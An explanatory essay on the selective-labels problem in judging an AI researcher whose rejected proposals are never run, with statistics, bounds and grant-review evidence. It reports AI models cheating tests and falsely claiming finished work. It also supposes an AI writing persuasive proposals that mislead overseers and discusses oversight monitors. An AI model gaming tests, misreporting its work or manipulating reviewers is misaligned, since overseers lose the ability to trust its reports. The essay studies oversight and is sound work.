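# Scoring an AI researcher when its rejected proposals are never tried

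## What overseers do not learn when they reject an AI researcher's proposal

An AI researcher is an AI system that proposes research directions and carries out the ones its human overseers approve. A company that uses one will want to know how good its proposals are, and the natural measure is its track record, meaning the share of its finished projects that succeeded. That record covers only proposals the overseers approved. They reject others, usually because they would rather spend the money on something else, and nobody carries out a rejected proposal to see what would have come of it.

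When overseers reject a proposal, they don't learn how it would have turned out. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. They have studied it mainly in bail hearings and loan applications, where a judge or loan officer acts as the overseer, and have developed several ways to estimate the missing outcomes or collect some of them. The same problem arises in AI research wherever people decide which of an AI system's ideas get computing time.

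### A single decision

In a hypothetical case, a company that trains language models, the programs behind chatbots, has an AI researcher that proposes reordering the training text so that harder documents come last. The project would take two weeks on a few hundred chips. Two overseers reject it. One remembers a colleague who tried something similar without success, and the other has a hunch that any gain would disappear in a larger model. They instead use the chips for those two weeks to test their own idea, a new way of removing duplicate documents. The trained model makes 1.5% fewer errors than before, and the overseers record the project as a success.

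The log now holds one result, from the overseers' duplicate-removal project. It has at most a line noting that they declined the reordering idea. Had they approved it, the log would hold a result for reordering instead, because two weeks of chips is enough for only one of the projects. The log probably also lacks their reasons for refusing. People seldom write a half-remembered failure or a feeling about larger models on a form. These are examples of unrecorded information, which is anything missing from the written record that the overseers knew or sensed when they decided.

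The reordering idea is an overruled proposal, a direction that the AI researcher recommended and the overseers rejected, usually in favour of another. It doesn't change the AI researcher's approved-only record, which is the success rate computed from approved proposals alone. So two AI researchers can finish a year with the same record even if one had many good ideas rejected and the other had many bad ones rejected.

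### Selective labels in bail and lending

Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) named the problem in *The Selective Labels Problem*. Their leading example is bail, where a judge decides whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. If the judge releases the defendant, the court finds out whether he comes back for his hearing. A detained defendant cannot miss court, so the court never learns whether he would have. In machine learning, a "label" is a known outcome from which a program learns to predict. The labels here are selective because the judge's own decision determines which cases get one. Judges try to release the people they expect to return, so the released defendants are not a random sample of all defendants, and a program that does well on them may do badly on the rest.

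Lending has the same problem, since a refused applicant cannot default. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls meeting it as a graduate student, when he consulted for a company that made very small loans and wanted to know whether software could improve on its loan officers. If an officer had made a loan that the software would have refused, the repayment data showed who was right, but there were no such data when the officer had refused a loan that the software would have made.

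When overseers reject a proposal that an AI researcher favours, they never get data on how it would have turned out. A lender can at least check its software's refusals against the results of loans that officers made anyway. An AI researcher that proposes only directions it favours gives overseers few refusals to check, apart from its implied view that the direction they chose instead was weaker.

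*From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) surveys the literature and lists the same problem in laboratory tests, child welfare investigations, hiring, student placement, financial audits and social media moderation, among others. A hospital, for example, does not learn the result of a test that no doctor ordered. Economists have long treated the problem as a form of sample selection, and lenders use procedures called reject inference to fill in the missing repayments of people they turned away. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) describes a common response, which is to ignore the problem and train and test on the labelled cases as if they were the whole population. A company does the same, perhaps without noticing, when it measures its AI researcher's judgement by the record of approved proposals alone.

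### The notation

A few symbols make the gap exact. Let X stand for everything in the written record about a proposal: its topic, its cost, the AI researcher's stated confidence. Let A be 1 if the overseers approve the proposal and 0 if they reject it. Let Y be the outcome the proposal would have if somebody ran it, 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Every proposal has a Y, including the rejected ones, in the sense that it would have turned out one way or the other. The log contains it only for some:

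Y = 0 or 1 if A = 1; Y = missing if A = 0.

The company wants P(Y = 1 | X), the chance that a proposal with features X would succeed. Its data give P(Y = 1 | X, A = 1), the chance that such a proposal succeeds given that overseers approved it. *Inference on High Dimensional Selective Labeling Models* (2024) sets up the bail problem in the same form, with release in place of approval. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) describes substituting the second probability for the first as changing the question. A program trained on the log estimates how often a case turns out as predicted when a human has already made the same prediction.

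An identity from elementary probability connects the two quantities:

Let X be what overseers know about a proposal when they review it, let A be 1 if they accept it and 0 if they reject it, and let Y be 1 if the proposal would succeed when tried. The probability of success given X is then P(Y = 1 | X) = P(Y = 1 | X, A = 1) × P(A = 1 | X) + P(Y = 1 | X, A = 0) × P(A = 0 | X). Overseers can estimate P(Y = 1 | X, A = 1) from the accepted proposals that are tried, and the probabilities of acceptance and rejection from their own decisions. They have no outcomes from which to estimate P(Y = 1 | X, A = 0), because rejected proposals are never tried.

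Overseers can get three of the four terms on the right from the log: the success rate of approved proposals, the probability that a proposal with features X is approved, and the probability that it is rejected. The missing term is P(Y = 1 | X, A = 0), the success rate that rejected proposals would have had.

If overseers decided by tossing a coin, the success rate that rejected proposals would have had would equal that of the approved ones. A company could also estimate it if overseers based their decisions only on the recorded features X and approved some proposals of every kind, because it could then compare approved and rejected proposals with the same features. That comparison is unreliable when overseers use unrecorded information. Two proposals can look identical on paper while an overseer has a private reason for preferring one, and if the reason is good, the preferred one is more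 likely to succeed. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) notes that human decisions commonly rest on factors missing from the data, which D'Amour calls "intangibles". More data of the same kind will not help, because the overseers' private reasons will be missing from it too.

### Two hundred proposals

In an invented example, an AI researcher makes 200 proposals in a year. The overseers approve 100, of which 50 succeed. They reject the other 100, of which 20 would have succeeded.

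| | Proposals | Successes if run | In the company's log? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 100 | 50 | Yes |
| Rejected | 100 | 20 | No |
| All | 200 | 70 | Only the 50 |

The approved-only record is 50 out of 100, or 50%. The unfiltered success rate, the share of all the AI researcher's proposals that would succeed if run, is 70 out of 200, or 35%. The identity gives the same figure: 0.50 × 0.5 + 0.20 × 0.5 = 0.35.

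The company in the example would not know about the 20. It knows that it rejected 100 proposals, but nothing in its log rules out that all of them would have failed or that all of them would have worked. If all of them would have failed, the unfiltered success rate is 50 out of 200, or 25%. If all of them would have worked, it is 150 out of 200, or 75%. D'Amour describes bounds of this kind in his commentary on a statistical framework by Ben-Michael and colleagues. In his account, the cases that the software would accept and the humans refused form an "ambiguous set", and the bounds come from assuming that these cases all go badly or all go well. The range widens with the number of disagreements. Here half of the proposals are ambiguous, so the range is 50 percentage points wide.

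The overseers in this example have good judgement. They approved proposals that succeed half the time and rejected ones that would have succeeded a fifth of the time, so the approved-only record overstates the AI researcher's overall success rate. Overseers with worse judgement could reject better proposals than they approve, and the record would then understate that rate, but the log would look the same.

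### Where research differs from bail

When a judge detains a defendant, the defendant does not miss his hearing, so his outcome is known for the purpose of predicting missed hearings. In the lending version, D'Amour explains, the analyst assigns a known, fixed value to the outcome of a refused loan and then ignores it. But rejecting a research proposal usually makes room for another project, which can also succeed or fail, and the company often most wants to know how the two compare.

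Dissent accuracy, the measure for that comparison, is the share of overruled proposals that would have done better than what the overseers ran instead. Calculating it requires the outcomes of both the overruled proposal and its substitute, but the company sees only the substitute's. The decision affects what happens afterwards, and the analyst sees what happened under only one of the possible decisions. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023), a framework for judging how humans and algorithms decide together, treats this as a separate difficulty from selective labels, and both difficulties apply to research proposals.

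The substitute's outcome still gives overseers some information about the overruled proposal. When the company scores every project as either a success or a failure, a successful substitute means the overruled proposal could not have done better, so the company can score the dissent as not correct without running anything. This applies to the reordered training text, because the duplicate-removal project succeeded. If the substitute failed, the AI researcher was right only if its own proposal would have succeeded, which nobody knows. Dissent accuracy therefore cannot exceed the failure rate of the substitutes.

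Dissent accuracy can vary while the unfiltered success rate stays the same. In the 200-proposal example, the unfiltered success rate is 35%, and 20 of the 100 overruled proposals would have succeeded. Dissent accuracy is 20% if the overseers' substitutes for those 20 all failed, and zero if the substitutes all succeeded.

Low dissent accuracy does not mean that the overseers chose well, either. If all 100 substitutes ran and only 10 succeeded, the overseers gave up 20 successes to get 10. Dissent accuracy would still be only between 10% and 20%, because in most pairs both projects fail and neither does better. To judge who should prevail in a disagreement, a company has to compare dissent accuracy with the share of cases in which the substitute did better, or score projects on a finer scale than pass and fail. A finer scale produces fewer ties, so dissent accuracy could exceed 20% even with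 the same 20 successes among the rejected proposals, since one failed project can be more useful than another.

The framework that D'Amour discusses assumes that the outcome of a case depends only on the decision in that case, not on how people reached it or what they decided in other cases. That is plausible for loans, where one borrower's repayment seldom depends on whether the officer lent to the next applicant. But research projects use each other's code and findings, and they compete for the same chips and engineers. Overseers may also give more help to a project they believe in than to one they approve without enthusiasm. "If every one were run" therefore has a definite meaning only if we stipulate that each proposal gets the budget it asked for and ordinary support, and that the company could have afforded it.

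### What counts as success

A clerk can check whether a defendant came to court. In bail cases, a court has some choice about which outcome to count, because risk assessments before trial may predict a missed hearing or a new crime (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025, *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*). Once the court has chosen an outcome, two clerks with the same files will mostly agree on whether it occurred.

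Two researchers with the same results may not get the same score. The duplicate-removal project cut errors by 1.5%. Whether that is a success depends on how large a cut the overseers wanted, whether it holds up in a second training run, and what else the chips could have been used for. Some projects miss their target but lead to a more valuable finding. The people who grade the result often chose the project, so they have reason to call it a success.

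Both measures depend on setting the bar for success before the run. If the overseers write down that a project must cut errors by at least 2% in two separate training runs, then 1.5% is a failure whoever proposed it. If they choose the bar afterwards, they can pass their own substitute at 1.5% and fail the AI researcher's next approved project at 1.8%, and nobody could tell from the log that the bar had changed. A fixed bar matters even more for overruled proposals, because the question of whether the reordered training text "would have worked" has no definite answer until somebody defines success. This is true whether the answer comes from a forecaster's guess, a statistical estimate or a real run.

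### How much AI research people still approve

The best public figures come from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In September 2026 Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced a prototype index of how far Claude had taken over the company's AI research and development. The index uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI, described in Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL3 the AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises. At AL5 it would find the problem, decide what work to do, and build, test and deploy a solution with no human involved.

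Anthropic rated 26% of its AI research and development at the "leads" level in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at "collaborates" or above, and none of the work it measured had reached AL5. The company built the index from internal records such as Slack messages and used its own models to make the ratings, so Claude was largely rating its own work. The figures are also self-reported, though the direction of the change is hard to doubt.

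The 26% is not a count of proposals, because a task that starts from a high-level prompt usually follows a direction that a person chose, and the index does not separate those tasks from ones in which Claude suggested the direction. In the same release, according to Mint, Anthropic said that an automatic monitor checks every action of its AI agents and blocked about one decision in 47,000 during August. The monitor stops individual actions that look dangerous, so its block rate does not measure how often people turn down Claude's ideas about what to study. Anthropic gave no figure for that.

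Choosing what to study appears to be the part of research that people will keep longest. HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor* reports Anthropic's view that humans stay in the loop because of "research taste", the judgement about which problems are worth solving, and that Claude was still much worse at this than at carrying out a well-specified experiment. This is consistent with an outside assessment by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, which reviewed internal data at Anthropic and interviewed its staff in the autumn of 2026. METR concluded that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own, according to Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish's summary in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

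### Why the record matters for autonomy

Research taste is also the ability that an approved-only record measures worst, because the record mixes the AI researcher's taste with that of the overseers who screened its ideas. This matters when a company considers dropping the screen. At AL5 nobody rejects proposals, so the company will get the unfiltered success rate. Suppose the company in the 200-proposal example trusts the AI researcher's 50% record and lets it run the next 200 proposals without review. If the proposals are of the same quality as before, the company will get 70 successes instead of the 100 it would expect from the record. A company whose overseers habitually reject good ideas makes the opposite mistake and keeps a review that lowers its output.

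There is pressure to decide soon, because human review takes time and AI systems produce more and more for people to review. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review had become the bottleneck inside the company by mid-2026, and HotHardware adds that an automated Claude reviewer now looks at all proposed code changes. Approval of research directions could also become a bottleneck and be handed to an automated reviewer. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) argue in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that common benchmarks cannot settle whether human oversight is keeping pace with automated research, and they propose new measures that companies and others could use to track it.

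Public evidence on the automation of AI research comes almost entirely from patchy, voluntary releases by companies, according to *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. Deeper access does not necessarily make the evidence public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster.

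No laboratory appears to publish how many AI proposals it has overruled or what became of them. Anthropic's release covers AI's share of the research, the oversight of agents and the division of computing power, none of which involves the results of rejected ideas. A laboratory may keep such a tally privately. Anthropic has said it will embed outside evaluators with access to internal data comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams, and they could ask for one. But a list of rejected proposals would give them only the number of missing outcomes, unless somebody had also tried to find out how the proposals would have fared.

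## How a record of approved work misstates an AI researcher's judgement

A company that counts its rejected proposals knows how many outcomes are missing, but not how much those outcomes would change its AI researcher's success rate. The size of that change depends on how well the overseers tell good proposals from bad ones.

### The size and direction of the error

Statisticians measure how strongly two quantities go together by their covariance. Here the quantities are approval (A) and success if run (Y), each scored 1 or 0 as before. The covariance is then the share of all proposals that are both approved and successful, minus the share that would be both if approval had nothing to do with success:

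Cov(A, Y) = P(A = 1 and Y = 1) − P(A = 1) × P(Y = 1).

The approved-only record is P(A = 1 and Y = 1) / P(A = 1), and the unfiltered success rate is P(Y = 1). Subtracting the unfiltered rate from the record gives

approved-only record − unfiltered success rate = Cov(A, Y) / P(A = 1).

In the 200-proposal example, 50 proposals were both approved and successful, a share of 0.25. If approval had nothing to do with success, the share would be 0.5 × 0.35 = 0.175. The difference, 0.075, is the covariance of approval and success. Dividing it by the approval rate of 0.5 gives 0.15, which is the 15-percentage-point gap between the 50% success rate among approved proposals and the unfiltered rate of 35%.

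The covariance can also be zero or negative. The table below keeps the 100 approved proposals and their 50 successes fixed and varies only how many of the 100 rejected proposals would have succeeded.

| Rejected proposals that would have succeeded | Unfiltered success rate | Cov(A, Y) | Record minus unfiltered rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 0.125 | +25 points |
| 20 | 35% | 0.075 | +15 points |
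| 50 | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 60 | 55% | −0.025 | −5 points |
| 100 | 75% | −0.125 | −25 points |

The company's log is the same in every row. The overseers chose better than chance where the difference is positive and worse than chance where it is negative.

A stricter screen usually makes the error larger. Suppose the overseers had approved only 20 of the 200 proposals and 16 of those had succeeded. The correlation between approval and success, which is the covariance rescaled to run from −1 to 1, would be 0.31, the same as in the original example. But the record would be 80%, while the unfiltered rate would still be 35%. So if a company cuts its chip budget and approves fewer ideas, its AI researcher's record can rise even though the proposals have not improved. The same problem arises when comparing the records of two AI researchers with different overseers.

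### What follows without any assumptions

The top and bottom rows of the table, in which the rejected proposals all fail or all succeed, are the ends of the 25% to 75% range. Economists usually trace bounds of this kind to Charles Manski's work on missing outcomes in 1989. In symbols:

P(A = 1 and Y = 1) ≤ P(Y = 1) ≤ P(A = 1 and Y = 1) + P(A = 0).

The width of the range is P(A = 0), the share of proposals that the overseers reject, and a longer log does not reduce it. A company that rejects half of its proposals has a range 50 points wide even after reviewing 20,000 of them, and one that rejects a tenth has a range 10 points wide.

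The success rate among approved proposals always lies within the bounds, because the rejected proposals might have succeeded at exactly the same rate. A company therefore cannot use the bounds to determine whether that rate is too high or too low.

Bounds on success rates can still settle some comparisons. If overseers approved 180 of another AI researcher's 200 proposals and 160 succeeded, its success rate across all 200 would be between 80% and 90%. That is higher than the rate of a researcher whose bounds are 25% and 75%, whatever the missing outcomes would have been. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (Liu, Molinari and Velez, 2026) proves a similar result for algorithms that make decisions about two groups of people. In some cases, the observed outcomes are enough to show that an algorithm could be improved. The analyst can then construct a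 replacement that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes would have been.

The company can narrow the range by making assumptions. If it assumes that its overseers choose at least as well as a coin toss, so that rejected proposals would succeed no more often than approved ones, the upper end falls from 75% to 50%. If it believes that between 10 and 40 of the 100 rejected proposals would have worked, the range is 30% to 45%. These ranges are only as reliable as the assumptions behind them. Running some rejected proposals, chosen by lottery, would narrow the range using actual results.

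### Why the AI's confidence can look uninformative

An AI researcher can state how confident it is in each proposal, and a company deciding how much review to keep will want to know whether that confidence predicts success. But if overseers run only the proposals that the AI is confident about, its confidence will vary little across the finished projects and so explain little of the variation in their results. Statisticians call this range restriction. Employers have the same difficulty with hiring tests, because they hire the high scorers, and among those hires, test scores seem to predict job performance poorly.

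The standard formula for the effect is

r(approved) = r × u / √(1 − r² + r² × u²),

where r is the correlation between confidence and results among all proposals, and u is the spread (standard deviation) of confidence among approved proposals divided by its spread among all of them. With r = 0.5 and u = 0.5, the correlation among approved proposals is 0.25 / √0.8125, or about 0.28.

The formula rests on the assumption that a given increase in confidence goes with the same average improvement in results among approved proposals as among all proposals, with the same scatter around that average. A correlation of 0.5 means that confidence accounts for 0.25 of the variance in results and other causes for 0.75. When selection halves the spread of confidence, the part due to confidence falls to a quarter of 0.25, or 0.0625, while the 0.75 stays the same. Confidence then accounts for 0.0625 out of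 0.8125, or about 8% of the variance, and the correlation is the square root of that share, about 0.28. The calculation suits results on a continuous scale, such as the percentage by which a project cuts errors, and is only a rough guide when projects either pass or fail.

A company can work backwards from 0.28 to 0.5, because it has the AI's stated confidence for rejected proposals as well and can calculate u. The correction is sound if overseers choose on confidence alone. It can fail badly if they also use unrecorded information. Suppose they approve most of the AI's high-confidence ideas, but approve a low-confidence idea only when one of them privately has a good reason to believe in it. The 200 proposals might then divide like this:

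| AI's confidence | Approved | Succeeded | Rejected | Would have succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 70 | 35 | 10 | 5 |
| Low | 30 | 15 | 90 | 15 |

Among approved proposals, high-confidence and low-confidence ideas both succeed half the time, so the AI's confidence seems worthless. Among all proposals, 40 of the 80 high-confidence ideas would succeed (50%), compared with 30 of the 120 low-confidence ones (25%). The log hides this difference because the overseers approved good low-confidence ideas and rejected most of the bad ones. The formula cannot recover the difference because it only rescales the observed correlation, which here is zero.

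Research on grant reviews may contain a real case. The National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, part of the US National Institutes of Health, ranks grant applications by reviewers' scores. Kaltman, Evans and colleagues (2014), in *Prior publication productivity, grant percentile ranking, and topic-normalized citation impact*, note that they had earlier found no association between the rank of the institute's heart research grants and how often other researchers cited the resulting work. Lauer, Danthi and colleagues (2015), in *Predicting Productivity Returns on Investment*, describe the evidence on whether ranks predict productivity as conflicting, and examine 6,873 heart research grants from 1980 to 2011. The institute had funded all of them, so the analysis leaves out the applications with the worst ranks. This range restriction would weaken any association between rank and productivity,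 even if reviewers could tell strong applications from weak ones. Reviewers may also be unable to rank good applications, and data on funded grants alone are not enough to determine which explanation is right.

Screening does not always make the next choice harder. *The effectiveness of journals as arbiters of scientific impact* tests this on journals, where editors reject some manuscripts at once and send the rest to reviewers. Journals that were good at spotting future high-impact papers before review also tended to be good at it afterwards. If editors had already picked out the most promising manuscripts, reviewers should have had more trouble telling the remaining ones apart. The study suggests that editors contribute differently from reviewers, by removing the weakest papers and those outside the journal's subject. A second screen loses less accuracy to range restriction when it depends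 on different information from the first.

### Rejected work that somebody did anyway

People sometimes continue work that a gatekeeper has rejected, and the results give some idea of how well gatekeepers choose. Siler, Lee and Bero (2014), in *Measuring the effectiveness of scientific gatekeeping*, followed 1,008 manuscripts submitted to three leading medical journals, the *Annals of Internal Medicine*, the *British Medical Journal* and *The Lancet*. These journals published 62 of them. Other journals published 757 of the rejected manuscripts, and the other 189 either changed beyond recognition or disappeared.

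On the whole the editors and reviewers chose well, and manuscripts with more enthusiastic reviews generally received more citations. But the journals had rejected all of the 14 most-cited papers, and editors had turned down 12 of the top 15 without sending them to reviewers. The editors showed no particular skill at recognising the very best papers, but this is weak evidence that they were biased against them, because the journals had rejected 757 of the 819 manuscripts that were eventually published. If acceptance had been unrelated to citations, the top 14 would all have been rejected papers about one time in three. Fiona Godlee, who edited the *British Medical Journal*, also pointed out that editors turn down some excellent papers for being outside the journal's clinical focus.

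Reviewers' opinions are still informative about work they help to reject. Clancy's *What does peer review know?* describes a study by the economists Card and DellaVigna, who followed papers that economics journals had rejected. The rejected papers with better reviews later received more citations. A company could therefore learn something from recording how close each rejected proposal came to approval, rather than only that it was rejected.

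Unlike a research proposal, a manuscript reports research that has already been done, so the findings exist even if a journal rejects it. However, publication in a famous journal may itself attract citations, and authors may improve a paper after a rejection. Grant applications are more like research proposals, because the applicant usually needs the money to do the work.

In February 2009 the US Congress passed an economic stimulus law that gave the NIH an extra $10.4 billion to spend within two years. The NIH normally ranks applications by reviewers' scores and funds them down to a cutoff, the payline, which depends on its budget. It used part of the stimulus money to fund applications below the payline that reviewers had judged good enough. The applicants had written most of these proposals before anyone knew the money was coming.

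*Project Selection in NIH* (Park, Lee and Kim, 2014) compared 2,790 of these stimulus projects with 9,866 regular ones that had answered the same calls for proposals. It scored each project by the citations of its most-cited article. Stimulus projects scored 9.9% lower, or 13.8% lower per dollar. They were also 2.2 percentage points less likely to produce an article in the top 5% by citations, but no more likely to produce no articles at all. By these measures, the NIH's usual choices were somewhat better than the next ones on the list, so the covariance between approval and success was positive but small around the cutoff.

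The citation gap came mainly from the R01, the NIH's standard grant for a substantial research project. Among smaller grants for pilot studies and exploratory work, Park and colleagues found little sign that the regular projects were better. They suggest that exploratory work may be harder to judge or that the NIH may deliberately take chances on it, but they cannot tell which. If exploratory ideas are harder to judge, overseers who reject an AI researcher's unusual proposals may be choosing little better than at random, and the record of approved work would then be nearly right for those proposals.

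When Park and colleagues compared stimulus and regular projects with similar recorded features, such as cost, team size and the applicants' earlier grants, the difference between the two groups almost vanished. They took this as a sign that the NIH had little insight beyond those features. However, they measured team size by counting the authors on the articles each project produced, and a project that publishes more will tend to have more authors. The comparison therefore partly adjusts for success, and may hide some skill that the reviewers had. This makes the result less encouraging for a company that hopes to correct its record using written information alone.

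Another comparison found no significant gap in citation impact per dollar. *Citation impact of NHLBI R01 grants* (Danthi, Wu and colleagues, 2015) compared 165 stimulus grants from the heart, lung and blood institute with 458 that had met its payline. The stimulus grants were smaller, with a median of $1.03 million against $1.87 million, and shorter, at 3.0 years against 4.9. They produced about 6 articles each, compared with about 8.5 for the payline grants. Median citation impact per $1 million, adjusted for subject, article type and year, was 2.15 for stimulus grants and 2.03 for payline grants, a difference well within chance. A company comparing rejected proposals with its approved ones would also have to decide whether to count success per project or per chip-hour.

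The NIH's grants to small businesses offer weak evidence for the same conclusion. According to Gowder's summary, researchers at Rutgers University and the University of Connecticut compared 19 extra awards that the stimulus paid for with 479 regular awards from the same competitions. On most measures, the regular awards did about as well as the extra ones or only slightly better. With 19 cases, a measured success rate near 50% could be off by more than 20 percentage points in either direction, so the study could easily have missed a real difference.

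### Why rejected work that survives is not typical

None of these studies shows how all the rejected work would have done. The NIH gave stimulus money to applications with good scores that had just missed the cutoff, not to a random sample of everything it had refused. Park and colleagues acknowledge that they have no results for applications that received neither regular nor stimulus funding. These were the great majority, since only 17.3% of new applications succeeded in 2009 and 2010.

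Rejected manuscripts have a similar problem. *Assessing peer review by gauging the fate of rejected manuscripts* describes a study of 500 submissions to a radiation oncology journal, in which 71.7% of the rejected manuscripts had appeared in other journals by July 2014. These had fewer citations on average than the papers the first journal accepted. The other 28.3% had no citations to count, and their authors probably abandoned some of them as weak.

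In the 200-proposal example, suppose the company later runs the 10 rejected proposals that its overseers found hardest to turn down, and 4 succeed. If it assumes that all 100 rejected proposals would have succeeded at that rate, it will expect 40 successes among them, when the true number is 20. It will then estimate the unfiltered rate at 45% instead of 35%, and conclude that its record was 5 points too high rather than 15.

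Rejected proposals that a company later revives are also likely to make the AI researcher's judgement look better than it is, because an idea needs someone to argue for it to get a second chance, and people tend to argue for ideas that have started to look promising. News from competitors is even more selective, because a laboratory that tries the same idea and fails has little reason to announce it. If a company learns about its rejected ideas only when a rival publishes a success, it will see only cases in which its overseers appear to have been wrong.

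### Failures that overseers count as successes

Even for approved proposals, the record contains the overseers' grades, which may differ from the true outcomes. If overseers grade 10 of the 50 failures among the approved proposals in the example as successes, the recorded success rate is 60%. The true rate is still 50% for approved proposals and 35% unfiltered. The record therefore overstates the unfiltered rate by 25 points, 10 from grading and 15 from selection. The no-assumptions bounds do not account for grading errors, because they count every recorded success as genuine.

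*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, gives reasons to expect such errors. Much of the research on AI alignment, which aims to make AI systems behave as people intend, consists of what they call "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks". These tasks have no clear test of success, and people make systematic errors in judging them. One example is deciding whether an experiment on a small model helps predict how a more powerful one will behave. Bowkis and colleagues also include choosing between research directions, so overseers may misjudge a proposal both when they approve it and when they grade the result.

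Training is the most important reason a record of approved work can mislead. Developers train AI systems partly on human approval, which discourages only the mistakes people notice, so the mistakes that remain are increasingly ones that reviewers miss. Bowkis and colleagues add that an AI can make errors that no human colleague would make and that reviewers do not think to check for. For instance, a research agent might give a test for deceptive behaviour a file name that reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. Reviewers may also hurry when they have a lot of AI work to read.

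If this is right, the same reviewers will miss more errors in AI work than in human work, and a comparison of the two records will favour the AI. Bowkis and colleagues argue for this but don't measure how often reviewers are fooled. They cite developers' own evaluations on coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. But those tasks were impossible to complete honestly, and Bowkis and colleagues say people can still catch many such errors fairly easily.

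The authors think this problem is worse in alignment than in capabilities research, where a benchmark soon shows whether a change helped. If the hypothetical company's duplicate-removal project did not cut errors by 1.5%, repeating the training run would probably reveal that. A false claim that a new method makes a model honest might go undetected for years. A company can make its record more accurate by regrading old projects once later work has confirmed or contradicted them, but this helps more with projects that have measurable results.

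Grading errors can also make a long record less reassuring than it seems. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers by the same AI, each offering evidence that the next model is safe. If all ten depend on the same mistaken assumption, they are all wrong. Likewise, fifty recorded successes that share a method are much weaker evidence than fifty independent ones.

### When the proposals themselves change

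Even if a company knew that its AI researcher's unfiltered success rate was 35%, that rate would describe the proposals the AI made while overseers were reviewing them. The AI might make different proposals without review.

In the division by confidence above, 80 of the 200 proposals were high-confidence ideas, with a 50% success rate, and 120 were low-confidence ideas, with a 25% success rate. If the AI no longer has to persuade anyone, it might propose 40 high-confidence ideas and 160 low-confidence ones. The expected number of successes would then fall from 70 to 60, and the overall success rate from 35% to 30%, although neither kind of idea has become worse. A shift towards safer ideas would raise the rate. We can't tell from either change whether the research has become more valuable, since one risky success may be worth several small ones.

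Researchers call a prediction performative when it changes what it predicts. For instance, a bank's lending rule changes how people fill in their applications. In *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) combine this with missing outcomes and distinguish two ways people can respond to a new rule. Applicants may improve their finances, which changes the mix of applicants but not how likely a person with given finances is to repay. Or they may make themselves look better on paper without becoming more likely to repay, so the same recorded features no longer imply the same chance of repayment.

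An AI researcher's mix of proposals could change, or the success rate for each kind of proposal could change. If only the mix changes, a company can recalculate the overall success rate from the rates for each kind. It cannot do this if those rates change too. They might fall because overseers used to suggest improvements before approving an idea, or because the AI had learned to write persuasive proposals and its stated confidence was no longer a reliable guide to success.

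Valdrighi and colleagues also show how a decision-maker can go wrong by repeatedly updating its rule using only the cases it accepted. In their example, every applicant would repay a loan, but the current rule accepts one group, a tenth of the applicants, and refuses the rest. A single number in the rule sets how strongly it favours the accepted group. If the lender could see every outcome, it would set that number to zero and accept everybody. But it sees only the accepted group repaying, so each update pushes the number towards the highest value allowed, even though the population never changes. The refused applicants never get a chance to show that the rule is wrong.

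An automated reviewer trained on a company's log of approved proposals could make the same mistake. If overseers have only ever run small changes to training data, and these usually succeed, the reviewer would learn to favour them. It would have no results showing that anything else works.

Valdrighi and colleagues propose giving each rejected case a range for its chance of success, then choosing the rule that does best if the missing outcomes are as unfavourable as those ranges allow. A range of 0 to 1 is always correct. They prove a limit on how far one update to the rule can differ from the update that full information would have produced. The limit shrinks as the ranges get narrower and as the rule rejects fewer cases. In a simulated lending market, their method performed nearly as well as a lender who saw every outcome.

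To narrow the ranges, they use results from cases that earlier rules accepted, assuming that the chance of success for a given kind of case changes only gradually when the rule changes. A company could check that assumption by relaxing its review a little at a time and comparing the new results with the old ones for similar proposals. If it ended all review at once, it would learn whether the assumption held only after the AI researcher had spent the budget.

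## Comparing lenient and strict reviewers

A company that relaxes its review step by step learns how proposals just below the old bar turn out. It may already have similar evidence if several people review proposals and some approve a larger share than others. If proposals are assigned to reviewers as if at random, strict and lenient reviewers see proposals of the same average quality. The lenient reviewers will then have approved some proposals similar to ones the strict reviewers rejected, and the company has results for those it approved.

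Researchers developed the method by studying bail courts. Some cities assign defendants to judges more or less at random, and some judges release many more people than others. A more lenient judge might have released a defendant whom another judge detained, and the court would then have learned whether he returned to court.

### Two reviewers with different thresholds

In the 200-proposal example, suppose a lottery sent 100 proposals to each of two reviewers. The strict one approved 40 and the lenient one 60.

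| Reviewer | Approved | Succeeded | Success rate | Rejected | Would have succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 40 | 22 | 55% | 60 | 13 |
| Lenient | 60 | 28 | 47% | 40 | 7 |
| Both | 100 | 50 | 50% | 100 | 20 |

The company knows everything in the table except the last column. The AI researcher has a record of 55% with one reviewer and 47% with the other, although it sent them equally good proposals.

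If the lenient reviewer would approve everything the strict one approves, plus some more, then about 40 of the lenient reviewer's 60 approvals are proposals that both would approve, and about 22 of those succeeded. The other 20 would then account for 6 successes, so proposals that only the lenient reviewer would approve succeed about 30% of the time.

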